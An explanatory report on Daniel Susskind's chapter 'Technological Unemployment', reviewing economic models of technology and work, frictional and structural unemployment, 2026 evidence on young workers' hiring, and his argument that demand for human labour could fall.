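# Daniel Susskind's chapter "Technological Unemployment" in the Oxford Handbook of AI Governance

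## The chapter and the economic models it reviews

Technological unemployment means being without work because of technological change. People have feared it periodically since modern economic growth began about three centuries ago, but so far large pools of permanently unemployed workers have not appeared. Daniel Susskind's *Technological Unemployment* (2021) is a book chapter about how economists have modelled the effect of technology on work, and whether their models still give good reason to expect that such pools will not appear. Susskind held posts in economics at Oxford and King's College London when he wrote it, and he takes much of the argument from his book *A World Without Work* (2020).

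The chapter is the thirty-third of forty-nine in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024), edited by Justin Bullock, Yu-Che Chen and five others. It runs from page 641 to page 659 and opens the section on economic dimensions, edited by the economist Anton Korinek. Susskind dates the chapter to 2022 in the reading list of a Gresham College lecture, *The Economics of Work and Technology* (2025). *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity* (Klinova, 2023), a summary of Klinova's own chapter in the handbook, dates the online edition to 14 February 2022, but some chapters were added later. The one after Susskind's, Acemoğlu's *Harms of AI* (2023), went online on 18 July 2023. This report describes the openly available draft of Susskind's chapter, dated 21 September 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

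In the early 1980s, the Nobel-prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief feared that computers and robots would drive more and more people out of paid work, much as cars and tractors had replaced horses. Susskind argues that the core economic models of the following decades almost ruled out this outcome, that the newest models allow for it, and that a lasting fall in the demand for human work therefore deserves serious attention. He adopts Leontief's general concern but not every detail of it. Many workers share the concern. In surveys Susskind cites, 30 per cent of American workers thought robots and computers would probably replace their jobs within their lifetime, and 30 per cent of British workers expected this within twenty years.

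Most of the chapter's argument is a history of economic models. Economists built each new model largely because the previous one could not explain something in the labour market, and each model's assumptions shaped what its users could imagine happening to workers.

### One equation for the whole economy

The oldest model in the review is the neoclassical production function. It describes the economy with a single equation, Y = F(A_K·K, A_L·L), in which capital K (machines, buildings) and labour L combine to produce output Y. A_K and A_L measure how productive capital and labour are. Technological progress is a rise in A_K, A_L or both. If A_L doubles, output is the same as if there were twice as many workers.

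Susskind presents this equation as a starting point that wasn't meant to explain any particular puzzle about wages, and he finds two faults in it. First, it can represent technology only as helping workers, since nothing in it corresponds to a machine taking over an activity that a person used to do. Second, it is opaque, because it makes a worker better at everything at once without showing what the technology did. He thinks later models kept both faults.

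The first puzzle was that graduates' wages rose relative to those of people without a degree, even as the supply of educated workers grew in many countries after the Second World War. A larger supply would usually lower their relative wages. Economists explained the rise with the thesis of skill-biased technical change, which was their main way of thinking about technology and work until about 2000. According to this thesis, new technologies, above all the computer, needed skilled people to operate them, so demand for skill grew faster than the supply.

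The formal version splits labour into two kinds. Susskind's doctoral thesis, *Technology and Employment* (2016), sets out the standard form, which in slightly different notation is:

Y = [(A_L·L)^ρ + (A_H·H)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is the number of unskilled workers, H is the number of skilled workers, and A_L and A_H are their productivities. The exponent ρ determines how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage change in the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers employed when their relative wage changes by one per cent. Firms compete, so each worker earns what one more worker of that kind would add to output.

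A made-up example shows how the model behaves. If ρ = 0.5, so that σ = 2, and everything else is set to 1, output is 4 and both kinds of worker earn 2. If a new technology that suits skilled workers then raises A_H from 1 to 4, output rises to 9, the skilled wage rises from 2 to 6, and the unskilled wage rises from 2 to 3. The ratio of the skilled wage to the unskilled wage doubles, even though both kinds of worker earn more than before.

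That last result does not depend on the numbers chosen. With ρ = 0.5, the unskilled wage is √(A_L/L) times the sum √(A_L·L) + √(A_H·H). The skilled technology A_H appears only in the sum, so increasing it always raises the unskilled wage. Economists call the two groups q-complements, meaning that having more of one, or making it more productive, raises the marginal value of the other. The skilled wage also rises whenever σ is above 1, which is also the condition for such a technology to widen the wage gap between the groups.

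The same formula also applies to the original puzzle. With σ = 2, the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages is √(A_H/A_L) divided by √(H/L). A fourfold rise in the number of skilled workers would halve the ratio if nothing else changed. If their productivity also rises sixteenfold, the ratio doubles. So the number of graduates and their relative pay can both rise, provided technology raises their relative productivity fast enough.

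Susskind grants that the model does this job well. He first objects to its result that no one can lose, because the wages of Americans without a college education have fallen. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) make the same objection to the older models in *Tasks At Work*. In their data on American wages from 1980 to 2016, proxies for this sort of skill-biased technology explain no more than a few percentage points of the changes in pay between groups of workers.

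He also objects that the model has almost no content. When A_H rises, skilled workers become more productive, but the model does not specify what they become more productive at. He takes this point from Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). His doctoral thesis quotes their statement that the skill-bias reading "merely labels the correlation without explaining its cause". Their attempt to explain the cause became the next stage of modelling.

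### Jobs, tasks and the ALM hypothesis

The three economists began by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task in this approach as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. The approach replaces the single production function with two equations, one describing how people and machines perform tasks and the other how tasks combine into goods. Combining the equations gives the original production function again, but keeping them separate lets an economist see a technology make someone better at one task and displace them from another.

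Susskind uses the personal computer as an example. In 1980 the United States had fewer than one for every hundred people, and by the end of the century it had more than sixty. With a model that includes tasks, an economist can explain that the spread of computers helped graduates by raising demand for the particular tasks that skilled operators performed.

The second step was a theory of what computers can do, known as the ALM hypothesis after its authors' initials. Autor and colleagues argued that computers replace people in tasks that can be done by following explicit rules, and complement people in problem-solving and complex communication. They called the first kind of task routine and the second non-routine, regardless of how boring the tasks are. Adding up a column of figures is routine because anyone who can do it can also write down the steps. Recognising a face is non-routine, though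 people do it all day, because nobody can explain how they do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had called the knowledge used in these two kinds of task explicit and tacit.

The distinction reflected how programmers built expert systems, the leading approach to AI in the 1980s. A programmer asked a specialist how she reached her decisions, wrote her answers down as rules, and had the machine apply them. If machines work this way, they cannot perform a task unless a specialist can explain how she does it.

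In his doctoral thesis, Susskind writes the model in the 2003 paper as Y = (L_R + K)^β · L_N^(1−β), where Y is output, L_R is labour in routine tasks, L_N is labour in non-routine tasks and K is computer capital. K is added to L_R because a computer can do exactly what a routine worker does. If β = ½ and a unit of computer capital costs 0.5, both kinds of work pay 0.5. If the price of computers then halves to 0.25, firms buy more of them until the routine wage has also dropped to 0.25, since no firm will pay a routine worker more than it pays for a computer that does the same work. By then each non-routine worker has four times as much routine input to work with, and the non-routine wage has doubled to 1.

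So in this model, unlike in the two-skill model, a technology can make some workers poorer. But it cannot make workers as a whole redundant. If L_N is zero, output is zero no matter how many computers there are, so there is always some work for people to do.

This account fitted a pattern that had appeared around 2000 and that the skill-biased view, with its two groups of workers, could barely explain. In many countries, workers in the middle saw their pay and share of jobs fall while employment grew at both ends, which economists call polarisation or hollowing-out. Much of the work in the middle, in offices and on production lines, was routine, while managers and professionals at the top and care or service workers at the bottom mostly did tasks nobody could write rules for. Polarisation may now be over, as Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) find that the American labour market is no longer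 polarising.

Susskind argues that the hypothesis failed because machines began to do non-routine tasks. Economists had thought machines could not diagnose illness, drive a car or identify a bird from a brief glimpse. By 2021 there were diagnostic systems, an app that identified birds, and driverless-car programmes at almost every major manufacturer. Susskind notes that the systems still failed on some illnesses and some birds, and that no driverless car at that time could manage without some human attention. By October 2025, when he gave his Gresham lecture, driverless cars were on the streets of San Francisco.

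The mistake was to assume that a system must follow rules a specialist can explain. Newer systems derive rules from large collections of examples, so a specialist's inability to explain how she works is no obstacle. Susskind's main case is a Stanford University system, published in 2017, that classifies marks on the skin as cancerous or not from a photograph. It was as accurate as twenty-one leading dermatologists, although no dermatologist had told it how to do the task. It relied instead on patterns in 129,450 earlier cases. Some of those patterns may be ones that doctors use without being able to state them, and others may be new.

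He also reports a flaw in the example. Some of the training photographs included a ruler, and doctors tend to measure the marks that worry them, so the system may have learned partly to detect rulers. Several of its developers raised this concern. Susskind answers that the system still appeared to outperform doctors on photographs it had not seen before. But if those photographs also showed rulers beside the suspicious marks, a ruler detector would have scored well on them.

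The example is therefore weaker than it first looks as evidence that a machine could replace a dermatologist. It is still evidence about how such machines work, and the rulers strengthen it. A system that relied on rules dictated by doctors would never have picked up "rulers mean cancer", because no doctor would have dictated it. This system learned without relying on doctors' explanations, so it could pick up misleading patterns as well as useful ones.

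At about the same time, Tyson and Zysman (2022), in *Automation, AI & Work*, also described AI as substituting for people in routine and "increasingly nonroutine" cognitive tasks. Susskind had already gone further in his doctoral thesis by proposing to drop the category. He would instead ask how costly it is to convert a task into something a machine can do, by any method, and he holds that in the limit every task can be converted at some cost. The chapter doesn't need nearly so strong a claim, because the hypothesis fails as a guide to the future if many non-routine tasks can be automated, even if some never are.

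### A boundary that moves

Susskind notes that many writers responded by drawing a new line, further out, between the tasks machines can and cannot do. He expects any such line to go out of date as quickly as the last. The models he prefers still divide work into tasks, but he calls them capabilities-agnostic because their builders do not decide in advance which tasks machines will never do. His standard example is a 2018 model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. These models grew out of the failures of the earlier two stages, the falling wages of some workers, and the surprising abilities of recent machines, rather than out of a single new puzzle.

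In place of the line there is a cut-off that comes out of the model itself. Imagine a hundred tasks in order, from those at which machines do best compared with people to those at which they do worst. Suppose a worker costs £20 for any of them, while a machine costs £1 for the first task, £2 for the second and so on. Firms use machines up to about task 20 and people after that. If machines become half as expensive, the cut-off moves to about task 40. Nobody had to say which tasks are routine, and nothing in the set-up stops the cut-off from moving again. (The wage stays put in this example. In a full model it would respond as well, and a lower wage would win some tasks back.)

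To measure where the cut-off lies in the real economy, researchers have built several indices of how exposed each occupation is to AI. Susskind calls this cut-off's movement "task encroachment", in which machines gradually take on more of the tasks that people do. He thinks this is safer to predict than any particular limit on machines, because one can be fairly sure that they will do more in future than they do now without knowing which tasks they will take on.

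A movable cut-off lets economists ask whether technology might harm workers at some tasks more than it helps them at others. That question had no meaning in the first two models, and the third fixed the answer in advance. Susskind still finds a milder fault in the new models. Economists who build them commonly assume that people will be better suited than machines to the entirely new tasks technology creates, which restores some of the earlier optimism.

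### How far economists changed their minds

Susskind reads this sequence as a shift over some eighty years from an optimism he thinks too narrow towards a growing pessimism. David Autor, the first author of the ALM paper, wrote his own history soon afterwards. *The labor market impacts of technological change* (Autor, 2022) also divides the story into four stages: a race between education and technology, task polarisation, a race between automation and the creation of new work, and uncertainty about AI. Autor agrees that the profession's traditional optimism has eroded as its understanding improved, but he ends in what his subtitle calls "vast uncertainty" rather than in pessimism. He writes that an even darker forecast would be natural, but declines to make one because it would treat the future as a fate to discover when it is something people shape.

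The order of events is also less neat than Susskind's four stages suggest. Acemoglu and colleagues trace the task models back to a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira, in which growth comes from innovations that move production from labour to capital. That was five years before the ALM paper, when the skill-biased view was dominant. Susskind also mentions Zeira as a precursor in a footnote. His history holds for the models most economists used, but less well for the ideas that economists were able to think of at the time.

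The 2003 paper that introduced the ALM hypothesis studied recent technological change, and its claim was about what computers do, at a time when they ran on explicit rules. A machine that learned to read photographs in 2017 does not refute the hypothesis as a description of those decades. Susskind's criticism applies to its later use by economists, Autor among them, who cited the supposed limits of machines as a reason why substitution would stay bounded in the years ahead. That argument required the hypothesis to hold for machines nobody had built yet.

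The approach that began with that paper explains past changes in pay well. Acemoglu and colleagues sorted American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and country of birth, and estimated how many of each group's tasks were automated between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks, its wage fell by about 12 per cent relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2 per cent. Automation and the creation of new tasks together account for 67 to 84 per cent of the changes in pay between groups.

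These figures measure how far some groups of workers fell behind others. Automation also makes the economy more productive, which can raise everyone's pay, but a comparison between groups cannot detect a gain they all share. The estimates strongly support analysing work by task, and they show that machines have badly hurt particular workers. Taken alone, they cannot show that overall demand for human work has started to fall.

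## Two forces and two kinds of technological unemployment

Susskind argues that a technology affects demand for human work through two forces at once. The substituting force displaces people from tasks that machines take over, which lowers demand for their work. The complementing force raises demand for people at tasks not yet automated. Whether overall demand for human work rises or falls depends on which force is larger.

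A randomised Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening shows both forces in one workplace. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, compared radiologists using AI with the usual pairs of radiologists working without it, among about 106,000 women. The radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for the pairs. In interim results, AI had reduced the scan-reading workload by 44 per cent.

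That reduction is the substituting force. The complementing force makes the reading that radiologists still do more valuable to a health service, because it now finds more cancers. A service that screened the same number of women would need 44 per cent less reading, and it would have to screen about 79 per cent more women to need as much as before. The trial did not measure employment, so we can't tell from its results which force was stronger.

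The substituting force is easy to picture as a robot in a worker's place, while the complementing force is less visible and works through several channels. Susskind thinks this is why people in the past overestimated substitution, underestimated complementarity, and wrongly feared mass unemployment. Economists also define "automation" differently. Autor uses it for any use of technology at work, while Acemoglu and Restrepo reserve it for machines taking over more tasks. Two economists could therefore disagree about whether automation raises demand for workers even if they agree about how the economy works.

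### What Keynes left unexplained

John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*. He defined it as unemployment due to our discovery of ways to save labour "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He expected the new uses to catch up, and called the problem a temporary phase of maladjustment.

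In his Gresham College lecture *Work, Out of Reach*, Susskind (2026) objects that Keynes never explained why people might fail to find new uses for labour. Susskind's two kinds of technological unemployment are two possible explanations. Either the new work exists but displaced people cannot or will not take it, or there is not enough of it.

The lecture also credits Keynes with coining the term, but the chapter correctly says only that he popularised it. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment?*, trace it to the American economist Sumner Slichter, who used it in the *New Republic* in February 1928. Slichter was writing about falling employment in American factories and railways, and he expected the problem to be permanent, whereas Keynes thought it would be temporary.

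### Work that people cannot or will not take up

Frictional technological unemployment occurs when the complementing force is still stronger than the substituting force and there is enough work, but displaced people cannot or will not take it up. Susskind identifies three causes, which he calls mismatches of skills, place and identity.

A skills mismatch means that displaced workers lack the skills for the available jobs. The chapter's evidence is mainly the rising pay of educated workers in the twentieth century, which the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz describe as a race between education and technology. In the lecture, Susskind argues that workers now find this race harder. British farm workers displaced by machines could learn factory work fairly easily, but many of today's better jobs require a degree or more. Governments struggle to get more than about 90 per cent of people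 through secondary school, or more than half through university.

This evidence shows that employers pay for skills. It is weaker evidence about unemployment, because someone without the right skills may take a worse job rather than none.

A place mismatch means the new jobs are not where the displaced workers live. The chapter cites research showing that American local labour markets differed greatly in their exposure to industrial robots, largely because industries differ from place to place. It also cites a survey from the COVID-19 pandemic, in which 71 per cent of Americans earning more than $180,000 could work remotely, compared with 41 per cent of those earning less than $24,000. The survey suggests that low-paid work is more closely tied to a location, but it provides little evidence on whether displaced workers can reach new jobs.

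The lecture has better evidence. Employment is still lower in Britain's former coalfields, decades after the industry declined. Machines were only one reason for that decline, but it shows that a local loss of work can last more than a generation. The American evidence is more mixed. Cities with more than a million people accounted for about 72 per cent of employment growth after the 2007 financial crisis, so new work was concentrated in large cities. But some declining industrial cities lost up to a quarter of their population between 2000 and 2010, which suggests that many people did move.

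An identity mismatch means that people stay out of work rather than take a job at odds with their idea of themselves. Susskind reports that half of South Korea's unemployed are graduates, and in the lecture he gives a newer figure of almost 60 per cent for 2024. He thinks many of them are holding out for work with better pay and status. His other main example is American men who have lost manufacturing jobs and, according to some observers, would rather not work than take jobs mostly done by women. Women make up 92.2 per cent of American nurses and 82.5 per cent of social workers. (The chapter also gives 92.2 per cent for preschool and kindergarten teachers, probably a copying slip, since the lecture gives 97.7 per cent.)

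Susskind calls identity perhaps the most significant of the three causes, but his evidence for it is the weakest. In a country where 60 per cent of workers had degrees, about 60 per cent of the unemployed would have them too, even if graduates were no fussier about jobs than anyone else. To show that graduates are holding out for better jobs, Susskind would at least need to compare their unemployment rate with that of non-graduates. Many of the Koreans he describes also seem to be young people looking for a first good job, rather than workers displaced by machines.

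The American percentages show who does these jobs, but not why men avoid them. Part of the problem may be skills, since a former machinist can't become a nurse without training. Susskind cites a study in which telling men that more men did such work had no effect on whether they applied, but men did apply more when they expected the work to reward ability. That counts against the simplest version of the identity explanation, in which men stay away because they see the job as women's work.

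### Too little work worth taking

Structural technological unemployment, the kind Leontief feared, occurs when there is not enough demand for human work at a wage people find worth accepting. It would remain even if everyone had the right skills, lived in the right place and was willing to do the available jobs.

Susskind treats technological unemployment as the extreme end of a continuum. When demand for workers weakens, the number of jobs may fall, or pay, security and status may fall instead. Some readers can easily imagine technology making work worse but not making it disappear. Susskind asks them to consider that wages might drop so far that some people would prefer not to work.

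A made-up example shows how pay can fall before employment does. Suppose 100 people do similar work for £20 an hour, and the lowest wage each would accept ranges from £5.10 to £15, rising by 10p from one person to the next. If weaker demand pushes the wage down to £15, everyone keeps working, so a count of jobs shows no change. If the wage then drops to £12, the 30 people whose minimum is above £12 stop working.

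The order depends on wages being free to fall. If a minimum wage or a union agreement holds pay at £20, employers will first respond to weaker demand by cutting jobs or hiring fewer people.

The two kinds are hard to tell apart when a displaced worker refuses a job because its wage has collapsed. Korean graduates who turn down badly paid work count as frictionally unemployed, but the structurally unemployed are also people who turn down work that pays too little. Suppose a translator used to earn £25 an hour, and agencies now offer her £9 to correct a machine's drafts. She won't work for less than £12. Her unemployment is frictional if a local school would employ her at £14 and she refuses because she thinks of herself as a translator. It is structural if every job she could get would pay about £9, even after retraining and moving.

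So the test is which other jobs would be open to her once the frictions were gone. But her £12 minimum depends on her savings, any benefits she can claim, and how she sees herself. She might accept £9 for work she respected. Because identity affects the lowest wage a worker will accept, some cases will belong partly to both kinds.

She might also stop looking for work, and then official statistics would not count her as unemployed. Küsters and Schneider likewise reserve "technological unemployment" for people who are seeking a job. Susskind uses the term more loosely, for people who find themselves without work. The American men in his example would not meet the narrower definition if they had stopped looking.

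Küsters and Schneider examined 153 articles that used the term "technological unemployment" in twelve major economics journals and found that most definitions were brief and imprecise. None of the 43 recent textbooks they checked used the term. They propose labels based on duration and on scale, from a single worker to a whole economy. Susskind's structural kind is closest to what they call permanent aggregate technological unemployment, a fall in overall demand for labour that nothing later offsets. His frictional kind has no single equivalent, because a mismatch can last for months or, as in the coalfields, for decades.

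To apply their labels, a researcher needs to know how many people lost work and for how long, while Susskind's depend on why those people are still out of work. The reason is harder to find out but more useful to know, since retraining helps only if there are jobs to retrain for. Susskind's terms can mislead, though, because economists usually use "frictional" for short gaps between jobs and "structural" for lasting mismatches of skills or place. Much of what he calls frictional unemployment would be structural in a textbook.

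### Evidence from 2026

Data on vacancies and pay could help distinguish frictional from structural technological unemployment. If the problem is frictional, employers with growing demand should struggle to fill jobs, and perhaps raise pay, while displaced people elsewhere remain out of work. If it is structural, vacancies and pay should weaken broadly, even for people with the right skills in the right places. The studies published in 2026 cover only some of this evidence.

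The most detailed evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses monthly records from the American payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4 per cent.

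Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the more exposed occupations had 89 at the end, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

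Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked for the two forces directly in data on what people asked Anthropic's model Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to do tasks for them. Where people mostly used it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Employment adjusted rather than base pay, so this case doesn't fit the pattern in which weaker demand affects pay first.

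These figures do not prove that AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) dispute that explanation in a critique of an earlier version of the study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and report that exposed and less exposed occupations sometimes diverged before ChatGPT. Accounting for how many graduates each occupation employs cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from about 18 percentage points to about 9. That might mean that something else was hurting graduates, or that AI affects graduates' work in particular.

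Payroll records also cannot show what happened to the young people these firms did not hire. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey, which includes people without jobs. They found no spike in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

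French data show a similar fall in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of 8 October 2026, that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Actu Alt Plus' *L'IA va-t-elle supprimer des emplois ?* (2026) puts the fall at 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

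The number of French contracts that ended also fell, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. A fall in permanent hiring might also partly reflect a move to temporary contracts. Some young people would then have lost job security rather than work, which is one of the changes in job quality that Susskind has in mind.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider slowdown. Such a slowdown can look like structural technological unemployment in aggregate figures, so researchers need to separate the effects of technology from those of the business cycle before they can say which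 kind of unemployment they are seeing.

In his February lecture, Susskind said that frictional unemployment would be the main challenge for now and for the next five to ten years. The later studies partly support this view, since none of them found an overall shortage of work that could be traced to AI. They give less support to the claim that frictional unemployment is already a pressing problem. Fewer openings in some occupations need not leave anyone out of work for long, and Fairlie and Wu found no clear rise in unemployment among the graduates most likely to be affected. Susskind's forecast of five to ten years depends on the complementing force remaining stronger for that long, as he expects it to, because it has been stronger in the past. He does not expect this to last indefinitely, and says that structural unemployment also needs to be taken very seriously later in the century.

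## The argument that demand for human work could fall

Susskind thinks the complementing force will weaken as machines improve, and that structural unemployment could follow. His argument has four premises:

1. Machines will keep taking on tasks that people do now.
2. As they do, they displace more people, which strengthens the substituting force.
3. They also leave fewer tasks at which technology can raise demand for people, which weakens the complementing force.
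4. No economic law guarantees enough demand for the remaining tasks to employ everyone who wants a job at a sufficient wage.

If all four hold, demand for human work could fall, though they do not show that it must. Susskind (2026) repeats the argument almost unchanged in *A World Without Work*, an April lecture that shares its title with his book. He describes demand withering gradually rather than collapsing suddenly, and calls this possible but not inevitable.

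The third premise is Susskind's main addition. Economists who built the newer models mostly treated task encroachment as a cause of displacement. Susskind argues that encroachment also undermines the usual reason for not worrying about displacement, that technology creates demand for people elsewhere.

### Three effects that help workers

Susskind divides the complementing force into three effects. The productivity effect occurs when technology makes people better at a task they still do. If customers then get lower prices or better quality, they may buy more, and employers may need more workers. The effect ends once a machine can do the task at a lower cost than a person. For example, machines now make candles, so hardly anyone's job depends on how productive a candle-maker is.

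In the lecture, Susskind gives the example of chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and afterwards argued that a person and a machine together would beat any machine alone. In a 2005 online tournament, such teams beat the strongest computers. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero trained itself for a day and then won a hundred-game match against the best existing chess program without losing a game. Susskind concludes that a human partner no longer adds anything. The match did not test this directly, because both players were machines. Susskind also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks people now add nothing to such teams.

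The productivity effect can be uneven even where people keep part of the work, because a technology can make the remaining work more valuable and still leave fewer people doing it. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compared two American occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost mostly their easier tasks. Their typical real pay rose from about $13 to $18 an hour, but their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, and their pay fell while their number nearly tripled.

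In the bigger-pie effect, a more productive economy raises incomes, so people can afford more, and either people or machines have to produce what they buy. British farms now produce about five times as much as in 1860 with about a tenth of the workers, so growing demand for food did not mean growing demand for farm workers. But this is only one industry, and many of the people who left farming found work in others. In the chapter, Susskind uses the fall in farm employment to show how well the economy has absorbed displaced workers in the past.

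Displaced workers found new jobs through the changing-pie effect. People buy different things as they get richer, so new industries can employ workers whom older ones no longer need. Susskind suggests that new industries may need fewer people by comparing the most valuable American companies of different periods. AT&T had 758,611 employees in 1964, while Apple had 132,000 in 2018 and Microsoft had 131,000 in 2019.

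These headcounts are almost no evidence about the whole economy. A company's market value depends on its expected profits, not on how many people it employs. Apple's headcount also leaves out the people who assemble its phones, because they work for other companies. Research on robots shows that single companies can be misleading. French firms that were quick to adopt robots hired more people, but their competitors shed workers and jobs fell overall, according to Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*. Acemoglu (2025) cites similar evidence from the Netherlands that robot adopters grew at their rivals' expense.

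The lecture has a better statistic, because it covers the whole country. Industries created in the first decade of this century accounted for only about half a per cent of American employment. However, this figure leaves out new kinds of work in old industries.

All three effects help workers only if people remain the most efficient choice for the tasks that come into demand. Susskind calls this the superiority assumption, and thinks economists have relied on it without noticing. In *Technological Unemployment in the Era of AI*, D'Orlando makes a similar criticism of older theories in which falling wages and rising demand restore full employment. He argues that nearly all of them assume machines can never completely replace people.

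Susskind uses "most efficient" to mean cheapest per unit of output, so wages matter as well as ability. Someone slower than a machine can still be cheaper if she accepts low enough pay. The practical question is whether people can compete at a wage they would find worth accepting.

### A model of the argument

The chapter has no equations, but Susskind had already put the argument into mathematical form in *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (2017). In the model, making any good takes two tasks. Traditional capital (machines that cannot do what people do) performs one. Either a person or "advanced capital" (machines that can do what people do) performs the other.

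The goods lie along a line from 0 to 1, starting with those for which advanced capital is best suited compared with people. Advanced capital helps make the goods below a cut-off i, and people help make the rest. In equilibrium:

a_H(i)/a_A(i) = w/r_A = ((1 − i)/i) · (K_A/L)

Here a_H and a_A are the productivities of people and advanced capital at the cut-off, w is the wage, r_A is the cost of renting a unit of advanced capital, K_A is the amount of advanced capital, and L is the number of workers. At the cut-off, a person and a machine must cost the same for the same work, so a worker who is twice as productive as a machine must cost twice as much.

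The right-hand side of the equation comes from spending. Consumers spend the same amount on every good, and a share ψ of that money pays for the task that people or advanced capital perform. Workers therefore receive ψ(1 − i) of all income, and owners of advanced capital receive ψi. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of w to r_A.

Suppose, for example, that people's relative productivity is (1 + 4i)/3, there are as many units of advanced capital as workers, and ψ is 0.8. The table shows what happens if advanced capital becomes four times as productive, and then four times as productive again. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

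| | At the start | 4 times as productive | 16 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off i | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Wage relative to machine rental (w/r_A) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Workers' share of income | 40% | 20% | 7% |
| Output (start = 1) | 1 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Real wage (start = 1) | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

After the first improvement, the economy is twice as large but workers' share of it has halved, so their real wage hardly changes. The owners of advanced capital receive three times as much as before. After the second improvement, output has grown fivefold but the real wage is 10 per cent lower than at the start.

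Susskind goes further and concludes that wages fall towards zero. He needs a dynamic version of the model for this, because any single improvement leaves people with some tasks and a positive wage. In the dynamic version, advanced capital keeps becoming more productive, and its owners also save and buy more of it. Quadrupling the number of machines moves the cut-off exactly as far as quadrupling each machine's productivity, so the two kinds of growth reinforce each other.

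Adding machines normally lowers the return on each one, which discourages further investment. In this model, a higher cut-off, i, partly offsets that fall by spreading the machines over more goods. The economy cannot reach a steady state until i reaches 1, when people have no tasks left and all income goes to the owners of capital.

This result depends heavily on Susskind's assumption that only advanced capital accumulates while traditional capital stays fixed. Workers and advanced machines both need traditional capital, so as the machines multiply, less is left for each worker. If traditional capital had also quadrupled in the first improvement in the table, the real wage would have risen by about 32 per cent. If both kinds of capital kept growing at the same rate, the wage would eventually level off rather than fall to zero.

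The result also depends on the assumption that people spend fixed shares of their income on different goods. As machine-made goods become cheaper, people might spend a larger share on things that still need human work, and workers' share of income would then fall more slowly. The model is best read as proof that the pessimistic outcome is consistent with standard economics, not as a forecast.

### New tasks and the fate of horses

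The 2017 model also does not include the creation of new tasks, which many economists see as the best reason for optimism. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) answer Leontief's comparison with horses in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, the working-paper version of their 2018 model. They argue that people have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks, and that horses did not.

In their model, automation makes labour cheaper, which gives firms less reason to automate further and more reason to invent tasks for people. A burst of automation therefore tends to correct itself. As evidence that new kinds of work have mattered, they report that faster growth in occupations with new job titles accounts for about half of the 17.5 per cent growth in American employment between 1980 and 2007.

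Susskind asks why the same mechanism did not keep horses in work. Horses also became cheaper when machines displaced them, which should have given firms a reason to invent new tasks for them. He thinks firms did not do so because machines could do everything useful that horses could still do, and more cheaply. Low pay therefore encourages firms to create tasks only for workers who can still do something useful that a machine cannot do more cheaply.

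This reply shows that Acemoglu and Restrepo's optimism depends on their assumption that people have the advantage in new tasks. It does not refute their model, because they make that assumption openly. New job titles from the 1980s and 1990s are good evidence that the assumption held then, but weaker evidence that it would hold if machines could learn a new task as quickly as a person can.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also allow for worse outcomes. If automating tasks becomes permanently easier relative to creating new ones, employment and workers' share of income settle at lower levels. If capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines end up performing every task.

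### Comparative advantage

Another objection is that people would have work even if machines were better at everything. Suppose a machine can check 100 invoices or write 10 letters in an hour, while a person can check one invoice or write one letter. In the time it takes to write a letter, the machine could check ten invoices, while the person could check only one. So it is efficient for the machine to check invoices and the person to write letters.

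The person's wage depends on how scarce the machines are. If an hour of machine time costs £200, a letter written by machine costs £20, and the person can earn up to £20 an hour. If machine time costs £1 an hour, the letter costs 10p, and she can earn at most 10p an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees that she has useful work, but the pay may be too low to live on.

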